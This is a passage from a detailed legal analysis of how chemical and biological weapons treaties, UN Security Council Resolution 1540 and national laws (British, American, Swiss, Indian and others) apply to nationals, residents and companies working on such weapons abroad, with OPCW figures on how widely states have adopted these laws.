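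The group missed its target date. Delegates had agreed about half of the draft when the December 2025 session closed (CBW Events, 2025). One day in February 2026, they agreed a paragraph on awareness-raising, the only progress on national implementation that *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) records for that day. By the end of August they had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. The small groups that met to settle the rest dealt with trade sanctions, information-sharing, verification, a trust fund and scientific advice. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), which covers the whole August session, mentions no proposal on nationals abroad.

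The last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026. Agreement on individual paragraphs is provisional, so if delegates cannot adopt the whole report, no government is committed to any part of it. Even if adopted, the report would only make recommendations to the next review conference in 2027. The October 2025 draft recommends a further working group on compliance and verification that could propose binding measures, but the group's list of topics does not include criminal law.

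### Resolution 1540: a duty to adopt and enforce

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council take compulsory measures against threats to peace. All UN members must, under the Charter, carry out the Council's decisions, so the resolution binds even states that have joined neither the Biological nor the Chemical Weapons Convention.

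Paragraph 2 requires every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-State actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The laws must also cover attempting, assisting or financing any of these activities, or taking part in them as an accomplice. This fills several of the gaps in Article IV, which does not mention use, transfer or assistance.

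The word "enforce" in paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 is stronger than any in Article VII of the chemical treaty. A state that passed a law and then never investigated anyone under it would be in breach. But the paragraph does not oblige a state to bring any particular case, to prosecute or extradite suspects, or to make the laws criminal. Paragraph 3, on export controls, requires "criminal or civil penalties", so the Council evidently did not regard prosecution as the only way to enforce a rule.

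Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 does not mention acts abroad. The phrase "any non-State actor" could be read as having no geographical limit, and so as including nationals wherever they are, but that reading would also include foreigners in foreign countries and require every state to claim universal jurisdiction. Nothing else in the resolution suggests so large a duty.

Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 does not mention nationals abroad, and an earlier resolution makes it harder to argue that it implies a duty to cover them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which requires states to criminalize raising money for terrorism "by their nationals or in their territories". The Council could have used similar wording in Resolution 1540 in 2004, but did not. A state can satisfy the wording of paragraph 2 with a law that applies only on its own territory. States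 may go further, and the 1540 Committee's matrices record whether they have.

### People who work for a foreign government

Resolution 1540 defines a non-State actor as a person or company "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Because "any State" includes foreign states, a national who works for one can fall outside the definition.

If a biologist joins another government's secret germ weapons programme and acts under that government's lawful authority, paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 does not require the biologist's home country to have a law against the work. The same holds for a company that builds the programme's laboratory under a government contract. A freelance supplier's position is less certain, because selling to a government is not the same as acting under its authority.

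Much then depends on the meaning of "lawful", which the resolution does not explain. If it means lawful under the host country's own law, an official order or contract would normally be enough. If it means lawful under international law, a government that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention cannot lawfully authorize anyone to make biological weapons, so the biologist would be a non-State actor. The second reading would serve the resolution's purpose better, but it would turn many of a state's own weapons scientists into non-State actors, which strains the ordinary meaning of the term. On either reading, someone working for a state outside the relevant treaty is more likely to escape the definition.

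This leaves a gap specific to biological weapons. If a chemist goes to work for a foreign nerve agent programme, Article VII(1)(c) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the home country to have a law that covers the work, whoever the employer is. If a biologist joins a foreign government's weapons programme, the home country has only the review conferences' request to act on, because Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention probably does not extend to work abroad and Resolution 1540 may not cover work for a government.

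### The Security Council as legislator

Resolution 1540 was controversial because it set general rules for all states, with no end date and not tied to any particular country or crisis. States usually accept such rules by negotiating a treaty and deciding whether to join.

In the Council's open debate before the vote, India objected that the Council could upset the Charter's balance between it and the General Assembly, where every member has a seat, by legislating. India also refused to accept any obligation derived from treaties it had not joined, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan argued that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation and disarmament. Both countries were concerned that fifteen governments could change the criminal law of all the others.

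Supporters replied that the existing treaties dealt mainly with states and left a dangerous gap around private suppliers and terrorists. A new treaty would take years, and the countries of most concern might not join it. The Charter lets the Council decide what threatens peace and does not expressly limit it to threats from a named country. Resolution 1373 had already imposed general duties in 2001. Resolution 1540 also leaves each state to choose its own laws, and paragraph 5 provides that it does not alter the parties' rights and duties under the weapons treaties. Algeria held that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate for the world, but accepted the resolution as an exceptional response to an urgent gap.

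The objectors had a reasonable point about how the Council made the rules, but it has had little effect on whether states treat them as binding. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted in favour. In 2006 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention recalled that the resolution "places obligations on all states" and described it as consistent with the convention. The *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011), which the parties adopted by consensus with India and Pakistan taking part, recognised the contribution of the resolution's "full and effective implementation".

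The dispute affects how to interpret the resolution, which does not mention acts abroad. States that doubted the Security Council's power to legislate at all are unlikely to accept duties it did not spell out, and a duty to punish nationals for work in other countries would be a substantial one to leave out of the text.

The Council set up the 1540 Committee for two years and has renewed it several times. Resolution 2663, of November 2022, extends its mandate to 30 November 2032 and calls for two comprehensive reviews, the first before December 2027. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee, and a group of experts supports it. The committee examines states' reports on their laws and matches governments that need help with those that offer it. It does not investigate suspects or prosecute anyone.

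### The three texts compared

| | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII(1) | Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Resolution 1540, paragraph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | 193 parties | About 190 parties | All 193 UN members |
| Persons whom national law must cover | People and companies on the party's territory or elsewhere under its jurisdiction; its own citizens anywhere | Not specified; includes private activity | Non-State actors, including companies; perhaps not those working for a foreign government |
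| Nationals' acts abroad | Binding duty | Probably no duty; a request since 1991 | Silent |
| Companies' acts abroad | No duty | Probably no duty; a request since 2006 | Silent |
| Duty to enforce | Must enact penal law; no clear duty to prosecute citizens for acts abroad | Must "prohibit and prevent"; no mention of prosecution | Must "adopt and enforce" laws; no duty to bring a particular case |

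## How national laws reach citizens, residents and companies abroad

A state that wants to punish weapons work abroad has to decide whom its law will cover there. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to cover their own citizens, but lets each legislature decide whether to cover foreign residents and companies, what sentences to set and who may start a prosecution. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 leave almost everything to each state. National laws therefore differ so much that Swiss prosecutors could charge someone whom American prosecutors could not charge on the same facts.

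### Citizens and residents

Britain's main ban on chemical weapons is in section 2 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Section 3 extends it to acts abroad by United Kingdom nationals, companies incorporated in the United Kingdom, and Scottish partnerships, which, unlike ordinary English ones, are legal persons. "United Kingdom national" means a British citizen or a member of one of five other classes of British nationality, including British National (Overseas), which Britain created for people from Hong Kong. Because the extension to individuals depends on nationality and not residence, it covers a British National (Overseas) who has never lived in Britain and makes sarin in a third country, but not a French chemist who does the same after living in London for thirty years.

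The *Biological Weapons Act 1974* had no clause on acts abroad for its first 27 years. Parliament added one in December 2001, as part of an anti-terrorism law, and applied it to the same categories of people and companies as the 1996 act.

American law also leaves out residents. Section 229 of the federal criminal code, added by the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, covers acts abroad by a "national of the United States". So does section 175, the ban in the U.S. Code's chapter *Biological Weapons* (2017). A permanent resident is not a national, as a federal appeals court confirmed in a 2006 immigration case published by FindLaw, citing an earlier ruling that long residence does not make someone a national. Both sections also cover offences against Americans, whoever commits them, and section 229 adds offences against American government property.

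Germany tightened its War Weapons Control Act after German firms had helped Libya build a poison gas plant. The act applies to offenders abroad only if they are German, and the separate act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same limit.

These countries may be in a minority. Gibson and Shirazyan closely examined the laws of 36 states and found that the vast majority extended jurisdiction to residents as well as citizens. They often had to work from general penal codes and machine translations, so some of those laws may be narrower than they appear. They cite Article 34 of Switzerland's War Material Act of 1996 as typical. It covers work abroad on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons if the offender "is Swiss or is domiciled in Switzerland". Gibraltar, a British territory, also departed from the British model. An earlier version of its *Weapons of Mass Destruction*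 act (2004) covered biological weapons work abroad by Gibraltarians and by anyone "normally resident" in Gibraltar.

The Parliament of India's *Weapons of Mass Destruction and Their Delivery Systems* act (2005) covers residents only for some offences. It forbids them to broker banned deals for payment, and it controls transfers of sensitive technology between foreign countries if a citizen or resident of India makes or controls the transfer. Both provisions fit an intermediary who arranges deals by telephone and never handles a weapon. For making the weapons abroad, the act refers to citizens and companies but not to residents.

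Supporters of covering residents can point out that a foreign chemist with a house and family in Geneva is as likely to return there as a Swiss one. Almost every state belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the chemist's country of nationality should already have a law that covers the work, but it may have little interest in prosecuting someone who left decades ago. But residence is harder to prove than citizenship. A chemist who spends most of the year at a foreign laboratory can argue that they now live there, and a court would have to settle that before it could consider the weapons charge.

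### Nationality acquired after the act

The British and American laws appear to depend on a person's nationality at the time of the act. The Biological Weapons Act applies to acts abroad "only if they are done by a United Kingdom person", and section 229 covers conduct "committed by a national". On this reading, the nationality clause would not cover a chemist who makes nerve agents abroad and becomes British five years later, but it would cover one who was British at the time and later gave up that citizenship.

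According to Gibson and Shirazyan, Austria's law also covers people who became Austrian after the offence, provided they are still Austrian at the time of the trial. Germany's general rule on crimes abroad similarly includes people who became German later. Such rules matter most in countries that refuse to extradite their own citizens. Without them, a suspect could avoid both extradition and trial there by becoming a citizen.

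Such a rule can seem unfair because it applies a country's criminal law to someone who had no connection with that country when they acted. Austria reduces the unfairness by requiring the act to have also been a crime where it took place. Germany's general rule has a similar condition, although it also covers acts in places where no criminal law applies. With that condition, becoming a citizen changes which court can try a person but does not make their earlier lawful conduct a crime.

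Some of the 36 states also specify that a second nationality is no defence. Without such a provision, a dual citizen might argue that only the other country had the right to prosecute.

### Work that the host country allows

Dual criminality, the requirement that an act also be a crime where it was committed, protects new citizens. But Austria would breach Article VII(1)(c) of the Chemical Weapons Convention if its courts applied that requirement to a citizen who made sarin in a country that doesn't ban it.

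The other countries avoid the problem in different ways. Switzerland's Article 34 applies "irrespective of the law of the place of commission", and the two German acts use an equivalent phrase. The British acts do not mention foreign law, but they allow a court to treat an offence committed abroad as if it had taken place anywhere in the United Kingdom. This determines which British court may hear the case and makes the host country's law irrelevant. The American sections also set no condition about foreign law.

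Switzerland requires that the act violate an international agreement to which Switzerland is a party, rather than the host country's law. Defendants can't complain that Switzerland is imposing a purely Swiss rule abroad, because most of the world has accepted the same ban. But the test is awkward, because a chemist cannot strictly violate a treaty to which only states are parties. A court would presumably ask whether the treaty forbids that kind of work.

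### British and Indian companies

No treaty obliges a state to punish its companies for weapons work abroad, but Britain and India both do. Britain decides which companies are British by where they were incorporated. A company formed in Panama but run from London is therefore not covered for its work abroad, although prosecutors could still charge it for what its managers did in London.

Companies can incorporate wherever they like, including in nearby tax havens, so both British acts allow the government to extend the clause to companies from the Channel Islands, the Isle of Man and the colonies. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996 (Jersey) Order 1998* did this for companies incorporated in Jersey. *The Chemical Weapons (Overseas Territories) Order 2005* made similar provision for companies incorporated in the overseas territories it covers.

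British law does not treat a subsidiary incorporated abroad as British. The 2001 anti-terrorism law partly fills this gap by making it an offence for a British person or company to help a foreigner do banned weapons work abroad. A parent company that sent its subsidiary money or equipment for such work could therefore be guilty even though the subsidiary was not.

India applies its law to the subsidiary itself. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* covers the foreign "associates, branches or subsidiaries" of companies registered or incorporated in India. The act does not define "associates", which could include a foreign company in which an Indian firm holds only a minority stake. European governments resisted this kind of claim in the dispute over the Siberian gas pipeline. Other governments would probably object less to India's law, because nearly all of them have promised to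 ban chemical weapons themselves. They might still argue about which country should hold the trial.

India's 2005 act, which also covers biological and nuclear weapons, is worded slightly differently and applies to companies "registered or incorporated in India or having their associates, branches or subsidiaries, outside India". Grammatically, this describes the parent, not the subsidiary. India's explanation of the act, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), likewise refers to Indian companies with branches or subsidiaries abroad. A foreign subsidiary that made biological weapons could therefore argue that the act reaches only its parent.

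The small fine also limits what the 2000 act can do to a company. Under section 40, as printed in the Gazette of India, making chemical weapons carries between one year and life in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, little more than a thousand US dollars. A company can't go to prison, so the fine is its main penalty under that section, though confiscation of its goods could cost it far more. The 2005 act covers some of the same offences but sets no upper limit on the fine for making chemical or biological weapons, and it requires the heavier punishment when the same conduct breaks two laws.

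Britain and India can also punish the people who run a guilty company. In Britain, prosecutors must show that a director, manager or similar officer consented to the offence, connived at it or allowed it through neglect. India treats everyone in charge of the company's business as guilty unless they prove that they did not know of the offence or took all due care to prevent it.

### Whether an American company is a "national of the United States"

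American law is much less clear about companies abroad. Section 229 forbids "any person" to make chemical weapons, and the 1998 act defines "person" to include corporations, so the ban plainly covers companies at home. Abroad, it covers offences by a "national of the United States", which Congress defined by reference to the Immigration and Nationality Act. The biological weapons chapter uses the same definition.

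The immigration act defines a national as a citizen of the United States or a non-citizen person who "owes permanent allegiance to the United States". In *Perdomo-Padilla v. Ashcroft* (2003), a man facing deportation argued that he had become a national by applying for citizenship and signing a statement of allegiance. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed and held that a person can become a national only through birth or naturalization. The judges were not considering companies, but their reading leaves no obvious way for a company to qualify, because a company can be neither born nor naturalized.

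Other arguments suggest that a company could be a national under the immigration act. The act's definition of "person" includes organizations, so its wording does not rule out a corporation that owes allegiance. American officials routinely assign nationalities to companies under the act, because some trader and investor visas depend on the business's nationality. In *B-229212* (1988), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found the State Department's rules for doing so valid. In *JPMorgan Chase Bank v. Traffic Stream (BVI) Infrastructure Ltd* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a company from the British Virgin Islands was a "citizen or subject" of a foreign state, and dismissed as outdated the idea that a company's citizenship derives from its shareholders.

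These examples show that American law can give a company a nationality, but not that Congress did so in section 229. The visa rules concern companies from foreign countries, and the Supreme Court was interpreting a statute about which lawsuits federal courts may hear. Neither the rules nor the Court's decision depended on the definition that section 229 borrows.

A bribery law from the same autumn is stronger evidence that "national" does not include companies. In 1998 Congress extended the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials, to more conduct abroad. For that purpose it defined a "United States person" as a national under the immigration act or any company organized under American law. Congress would not have needed to list companies separately if "national" already included them. American courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute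 in the defendant's favour. An American corporation is therefore probably not a "national of the United States" under sections 175 and 229, and neither section appears to cover its work abroad on the basis of nationality alone.

This does not breach the Chemical Weapons Convention, and prosecutors still have other options. They can charge the company for anything it did inside the United States, such as approving the project or paying for it. If an employee who is a US national made the weapons abroad, section 229 covers that conduct. Prosecutors could then argue that the company is also guilty, since federal law often holds companies responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work.

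The government may also be able to act without a criminal conviction. The Attorney General can sue "any person" who violates section 229 for up to $100,000 per violation, and need only prove the case on the balance of probabilities. The President can suspend the export rights of any person within the United States who has violated the section. A company headquartered in Ohio is arguably within the United States even if its plant is abroad, and losing the right to export could hurt it more than the fine. But the company could argue that its work abroad was outside the section's jurisdiction and so did not violate it.

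When Congress banned private work on the smallpox virus in 2004, it included a broader clause that has no equivalent in sections 175 and 229. The clause gives American courts jurisdiction over anyone who conspires with, or helps, a person covered by the smallpox ban. A company or a foreigner who joined an American in such a project abroad would fall under it, however courts define "national".

### Sentences and permission to prosecute

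The statutes differ in whom they cover more than in how seriously they treat the crime:

| Law | People covered abroad | Companies covered abroad | Prison sentence for making the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1974 and 1996 acts | UK nationals | Those incorporated in the UK, and some from its territories | Up to life |
| United States, sections 175 and 229 | US nationals | Probably none | Any term of years; up to life for biological weapons |
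| Germany, War Weapons Control Act | Germans | No criminal liability for companies; administrative fines possible | At least two years |
| Switzerland, War Material Act | Swiss nationals and people domiciled in Switzerland | Not mentioned in the clause on acts abroad | Up to ten years |
| India, 2000 act | Indian citizens | Foreign branches, subsidiaries and associates of Indian companies | One year to life |

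The American chemical weapons law also requires a life sentence or the death penalty if the offence kills someone. That can complicate cooperation, since many countries will not extradite a suspect who might be executed. India's 2005 act raises the minimum sentence for making chemical or biological weapons to five years.

In England and Wales, a prosecution for making chemical or biological weapons needs the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser. The same rule covers attempts, conspiracies and helping someone else to commit the offence, according to the official guidance *Consent of the Attorney General to prosecute*. For lesser offences under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, prosecutors need the consent of the Secretary of State, a minister. According to Hansard (1995), the record of parliamentary debates, the Labour MP Harry Cohen proposed giving the Attorney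 General control over all of these prosecutions, but Parliament kept the division.

India requires the central government's approval before any prosecution under its 2000 and 2005 acts. The American sections have no similar requirement, although federal prosecutors already work for the Justice Department.

A consent rule makes sense in England, where private citizens can start criminal cases. Without it, a campaign group could charge a chemical company's directors with an offence that carries life imprisonment. But the rule also lets a government stop a case that might embarrass it, perhaps because its own officials had approved the exports. Article VII does not clearly forbid this.

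Since 2001, British law has also allowed the customs authorities to investigate suspected production of chemical or biological weapons abroad and to start proceedings themselves. They suit this role because the first evidence of a foreign laboratory may be an odd shipment of equipment or ingredients.

### A foreign manager under three laws

A Brazilian engineer has lived in the home country for fifteen years but has never become a citizen. The engineer's employer, a company incorporated and headquartered there, runs a plant abroad through a branch. The host country has no ban on chemical weapons. The engineer manages the plant, keeps a home in the home country and knows that it is the plant's work to make sarin for a foreign army. All the relevant decisions are made at the plant, no Americans work there, and nobody has yet used the sarin.

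If the home country is Britain, the law covers the company but does not directly cover the engineer, who is not a UK national. Prosecutors might still reach the engineer through the company. Under the 1996 act, if a company commits an offence with a manager's consent, the manager "as well as the body corporate shall be guilty", and this provision has no nationality limit. The engineer could argue that Parliament deliberately left foreign residents out of the clause on acts abroad and would not have brought them back indirectly. English courts have also read "manager" in similar provisions to mean someone who helps to direct the whole company, which the head of one plant may not do. The engineer's lack of seniority could protect the company too, because English courts have traditionally convicted companies only on the basis of what their most senior people knew.

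An American court probably could not try the engineer or the company. The engineer is not a US national despite fifteen years of residence, and the company probably is not one either. Prosecutors would have little basis for a charge under section 229, because there was no American victim, no damage to government property and no decision made inside the United States. If the plant had an American deputy manager, they could charge the deputy and perhaps the company, but probably still not the engineer.

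Swiss law produces nearly the opposite result to British law. It covers the engineer, who is domiciled in Switzerland, even though the host country allows the work. The company is more likely to escape conviction. Swiss courts can generally convict a company only if it is so badly organized that nobody can identify the individual responsible, and here the person who ran the plant is known.

If a subsidiary incorporated in the host country owned the plant, British law would not cover the subsidiary, and prosecutors would have to show that the parent company had helped it. Under India's 2000 act, an Indian company's subsidiary would still be liable. The engineer, as the person in charge, would also be liable regardless of nationality, unless the engineer could prove ignorance or due care.

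### Why some states cover everyone

In Sweden, the engineer's passport and address would not matter. The Swedish criminal code, as the OPCW quotes it, allows Swedish courts to try crimes against the Chemical Weapons Convention committed abroad, "irrespective of the perpetrator's nationality". The OPCW lists Belgium, Finland, Indonesia, Liberia and Switzerland as having also taken this approach, known as universal jurisdiction. It describes them as a limited number of states, since most have done only what the convention explicitly requires.

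Switzerland's War Material Act does not seem to explain its place on that list, because the Act requires the offender to be Swiss or to live in Switzerland. The OPCW may have been referring to another Swiss law. Other claims of universal jurisdiction may also be narrower than they appear. Fewer than half of the 36 states in Gibson and Shirazyan's survey claimed it in any form, and many of those limited it to crimes under treaties that bound them.

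The OPCW says only that these states acted "on the basis of the concept of state sovereignty", which explains why they could pass such laws but not why they wanted to. One likely reason is that the convention leaves a gap for foreign suspects. If a foreign chemist whom no other country could prosecute moved to Stockholm, Sweden could do little more than deport them without universal jurisdiction.

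Universal jurisdiction also has drawbacks. Sweden would depend on evidence and witnesses from countries that might resent the trial, and one of those countries might want to try the suspect itself. The legal basis is also weaker for making chemical weapons than for using them. Using them in war is a recognized war crime, so a state can often claim universal jurisdiction over it without relying on the convention. A chemist from a country outside the convention who had only made the weapons could object that neither that country nor general international law had given Sweden jurisdiction.

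A legislature can also leave a law's reach in doubt by accident. India's 2005 act is better read as not covering what foreigners do outside India, although one provision suggests that it does. That provision says that "any person who commits an offence beyond India" faces the same treatment as someone who committed it in India, which on its own would cover a Brazilian making biological weapons in Peru. But the next subsection lists the people to whom the act applies, and it includes foreigners only "while in India". The list would make little sense if the act already covered everyone everywhere.

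In 2011, the OPCW found no state that had used universal jurisdiction under its chemical weapons law to prosecute anyone for using such weapons. Denmark had relied on universal jurisdiction to charge a former Iraqi general over chemical attacks, but it did so under the law of war crimes.

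## How many states have such laws

By July 2025, 132 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had reported to the OPCW that their penal law fully covered their own citizens' chemical weapons work abroad. Nine more had laws that partly covered it. The other 52 had no such law on record, 28 years after the convention began requiring one. No treaty clearly requires these laws for biological weapons, and the last worldwide count, which seems to date from 2012, found them in only 44 states.

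### From 18 states to 132

In November 1998 only 40 of the convention's 119 parties had told the OPCW about their laws, and 18 of those had extended their penal law to nationals abroad. Later OPCW counts are much higher:

| Date | Parties to the convention | Parties whose penal law covers nationals abroad | Share of parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | 119 | 18 | 15% |
| 2011 | 188 | 114 | 61% |
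| 2013 | 189 | 122 | 65% |
| 2014 | 190 | 121 | 64% |
| July 2024 | 193 | 131, plus 7 in part | 68% |
| July 2025 | 193 | 132, plus 9 in part | 68% |

The 1998 figure is probably too low, since some of the 79 parties that had not reported may already have had a suitable law. Even so, most of the growth came early, with the count rising by 96 in the 13 years to 2011 and by only 18 in the next 14.

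Between 10 and 19 states have been added since 2013. The exact number is uncertain because the OPCW has no separate figure for partial laws in that year, and its count of 122 may include some. If it included all of them, it should be compared with the 2025 total of 141, which gives an increase of 19. If it included none, the increase is 10.

Parties wrote other parts of the convention into national law faster over the same period. In 2013 only 94 parties had a full legal definition of a toxic chemical, and 95 had a law that let ministries issue the necessary regulations. By 2025 the numbers were 143 and 142. Laws covering nationals abroad were once much more common than either, but by 2025 they were the least widely adopted of the 13 legal measures the OPCW expects of every party.

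One likely reason is that the countries with the easiest task acted first. Where a penal code already applies to citizens everywhere, a new ban on chemical weapons automatically covers what they do abroad. In a country that extends its law abroad one crime at a time, someone has to notice that the ban lacks a clause extending it, and the country then has to add one.

### How the OPCW pressed states to legislate

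In October 2003 the parties' annual conference adopted an action plan on Article VII, asking governments to send the OPCW the full text of their laws. In a follow-up decision in November 2005, the conference said it was imperative that states that had not met their obligations do so without delay. In 2009 it invited the OPCW's staff to report every year on each party's progress.

The count rose from 18 states before these decisions to 114 after them, but the figures don't show how much of the rise was due to the action plan. The convention also gained 69 parties between 1998 and 2011, and many older members reported on their laws for the first time. The OPCW's sample clauses made legislation easier to write as well.

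In 2013 the parties replaced the criteria for judging national laws, which they considered obsolete and ineffective. The new checklist sets out "initial measures", the minimum that a party needs even if it has no chemical weapons and no chemical plants to declare. It covers:

- definitions of the convention's main terms;
- controls on toxic chemicals and reporting of trade in the listed ones;
- the prohibitions themselves;
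- penalties for breaking them;
- application of the penal law to nationals abroad;
- a legal basis for detailed regulations;
- a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW.

The checklist has a separate item for nationals abroad, so the OPCW can point to that single missing clause in an otherwise complete law. OPCW staff also help governments draft laws. In the year to July 2025, they commented on laws or bills from six states and held review sessions with Namibia and with Sao Tome and Principe. At a conference for 23 African states, delegates acted out scenarios that showed why prosecutors need implementing legislation. Three members of parliament from the Marshall Islands visited the OPCW's headquarters to discuss their country's bill. The OPCW also pairs experienced governments with others that want advice, for example the United States with Guatemala and India with Kenya.

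### Why progress has slowed

Getting implementing legislation passed is hardest in the 27 parties that have reported none. Sixteen are in Africa, and most of the rest are small island states in the Pacific and the Caribbean. All but Eritrea and Papua New Guinea have told the OPCW of a draft law, but a draft can remain in a ministry for years. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and plan to start again. Only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's request for an update in 2025, down from 14 of 29 the year before.

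The OPCW attributes the delays to several causes. Some governments have more pressing business. Elections bring in ministers who know nothing about the convention, and officials who understand the draft move to other jobs. Ministries disagree about the text or don't know that it exists, and a few countries lack lawyers with the right expertise.

Low priority seems the most important of these, because free drafting help can make up for a shortage of lawyers but not for a shortage of parliamentary time. Tuvalu, for example, has no obvious reason to put a law on nerve agents ahead of its other legislation, and its government may doubt that any Tuvaluan will ever make such weapons abroad.

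That reasoning doesn't fit Libya or Syria, which are also among the 27 and both once had chemical weapons programmes. A Syrian chemist who worked on nerve agents for the former government could offer the same skills to an armed group in another country, and Syria has no reported law for prosecuting that chemist. The OPCW took up Article VII with the new Syrian authorities after the government changed in December 2024.

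Counting every state equally makes the gap look larger than it is. China, the United States, India, Germany, Japan, Russia and South Korea all report full coverage of their nationals abroad, so most of the world's chemists probably come from countries that have the law. But some populous countries, including Nigeria and Kenya, do not have it. If the number of states with full coverage keeps rising by about ten every twelve years, the remaining 61 parties will take more than seventy years to reach it.

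### States that lack only this measure

In July 2025, 150 parties to the ban on chemical weapons reported full penalties for breaking it, while 132 fully covered their nationals abroad. At least 18 states therefore punish chemical weapons work at home but do not fully apply the same law to their citizens in other countries.

OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) has a table that marks, state by state, which measures each party had in July 2024. Seven parties had every measure in full except coverage of nationals abroad:

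- Bahrain
- Bosnia and Herzegovina
- Cook Islands
- Ecuador
- Honduras
- Jordan
- Uruguay

On that record, a Jordanian chemist who made sarin in Amman would face prosecution, but Jordan would have no law against the same chemist making it in a country with no ban. Iraq and Qatar came slightly closer, since their laws partly covered nationals abroad and covered everything else in full.

The table does not show what a partial law lacks. Ghana and Nepal are also marked partial, and even that may be too high, since they had the narrowest laws on crimes abroad in the Swiss-commissioned study of 20 legal systems. Unless either country has a separate rule for chemical weapons, its courts could try few of its chemists for work abroad.

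In 2024, the Philippines had a full mark for covering its nationals abroad. It also had a mark for the rules on chemicals listed in the convention's schedules, but none for the general ban on chemical weapons. Chlorine is not in those schedules, so a Filipino who turned it into a weapon abroad might have broken no Philippine law that the OPCW had on record. In 2025, after reviewing the country's laws, the OPCW classed them as covering all the initial measures.

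The number of states with "all initial measures" was 128 in 2024 and 130 in 2025. These totals are close to the numbers of states that cover nationals abroad, but the two groups of states are different. Six of the 128 parties that the OPCW listed in 2024 had no mark for nationals abroad in its table: Bosnia and Herzegovina, the Cook Islands, Jordan, Nauru, Uruguay and Uzbekistan. Nauru had no mark for any legal measure, only for its national authority.

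The classification is also inconsistent. Bahrain, Ecuador and Honduras had the same marks as Bosnia and Herzegovina, but the OPCW put them among the states with only some of the measures. The OPCW also considers earlier submissions and assessments, which may explain the difference. The figure for the single measure is therefore the better guide to how many states cover their nationals abroad.

### How the OPCW makes its count

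Each spring the OPCW sends every party a diplomatic note with a form for recording its laws. It received 140 replies in 2024, the most ever, and 136 in 2025. Only 53 parties replied in 2014, so the count of 121 for that year relied heavily on old information. The apparent fall from 122 in 2013 may reflect only a corrected form.

When a party does not reply, the OPCW generally leaves its previous entry unchanged. Kiribati and Niue last updated their entries in 2010, the Comoros in 2011 and Lesotho in 2012, and all four still had full marks for nationals abroad in the 2024 table. These entries are probably right, since countries rarely repeal such laws. An old entry that records no law is less reliable, because the government may have since passed one without reporting it.

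Replies can also be wrong. Several governments have told the OPCW that they lack a complete picture of their own laws on chemical weapons, partly because ministries don't inform the national authority of changes. Some replies in 2025 described weaker laws than the same states had reported before, and a few governments corrected them after the OPCW asked. The OPCW has copies of at least some of the relevant laws from 159 parties, and an online system helps it spot contradictions between one year's answers and the next, but the count still depends mainly on what governments report.

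The Swiss-commissioned study allows a rough check of the OPCW's marks. The OPCW gives Ethiopia a full mark, but according to the study, Ethiopia always requires dual criminality before it tries a national for a crime committed abroad. Unless Ethiopia exempts chemical weapons from that requirement, its law falls short of Article VII(1)(c).

Rwanda's entry may be wrong in the other direction. The study found that Rwanda has a general rule for crimes its nationals commit abroad, but the OPCW's table gives it no mark for this measure. The same table shows no penalties for breaking the general ban on chemical weapons, so Rwanda may be able to prosecute its nationals for crimes abroad but have no complete chemical weapons offence to charge them with. Once it adopts one, the general rule might apply to that offence without a special clause.

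The OPCW's definition of the measure leaves out companies, as the convention does. The OPCW therefore gives Britain and the United States the same mark, although only British law clearly covers the country's own companies abroad. Its figures cannot show how many states could prosecute a company for running a chemical weapons plant in another country.

### Why a 2012 study found far fewer

In their 2012 study of Resolution 1540, Gibson and Shirazyan used a different method and reached a much lower number. They searched the 1540 matrices of 179 states for signs that national laws on weapons of mass destruction applied abroad, and found them in 51 states, or 28 per cent. Of these, 44 had such laws for biological weapons and 43 for nuclear weapons.

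Their findings on foreign residents and new citizens come from a second stage, in which they looked more closely at the laws of 36 states.

In 2011, a year before the study, the OPCW counted 114 states whose chemical weapons laws covered their nationals abroad. If both counts were complete, the study's count of states with some reach abroad should have included all 114. The 14 UN members missing from the 179 matrices could explain only a small part of the difference between the counts.

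The OPCW asked governments directly whether their laws covered nationals abroad, because Article VII obliges parties to cover them. Resolution 1540 does not mention acts abroad, so governments reporting to the 1540 Committee had little reason to volunteer the information. A blank in the matrix could mean that the state had no such law, or only that nobody had told the committee about one.

General penal codes probably widened the gap. A penal code can apply a country's criminal law to its citizens everywhere without mentioning weapons. An official filling in the OPCW's form could rely on that rule and answer yes, while someone searching the country's weapons laws would find nothing about conduct abroad.

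Some governments may also have overstated their coverage to the OPCW, as Ethiopia may have done, but this is unlikely to explain most of the 63-state difference. The OPCW's total did not fall when it adopted new criteria in 2013, and by then 130 parties had given it the text of at least some of their laws. The 51 states in the 2012 study are therefore probably those whose laws could be seen from UN records to apply abroad, rather than all the states with such laws.

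### Biological weapons

The figure of 44 states for biological weapons is probably too low for the same reasons. The error could be large, because a general rule on citizens' crimes abroad extends a ban on biological weapons as easily as a ban on chemical ones. But the rule applies only if the country has made biological weapons work a crime at home, and the OPCW's figures don't cover that.

Gibson and Shirazyan's worldwide count of states whose biological weapons laws apply to acts abroad seems to be the most recent, and no organisation is responsible for keeping a better one.

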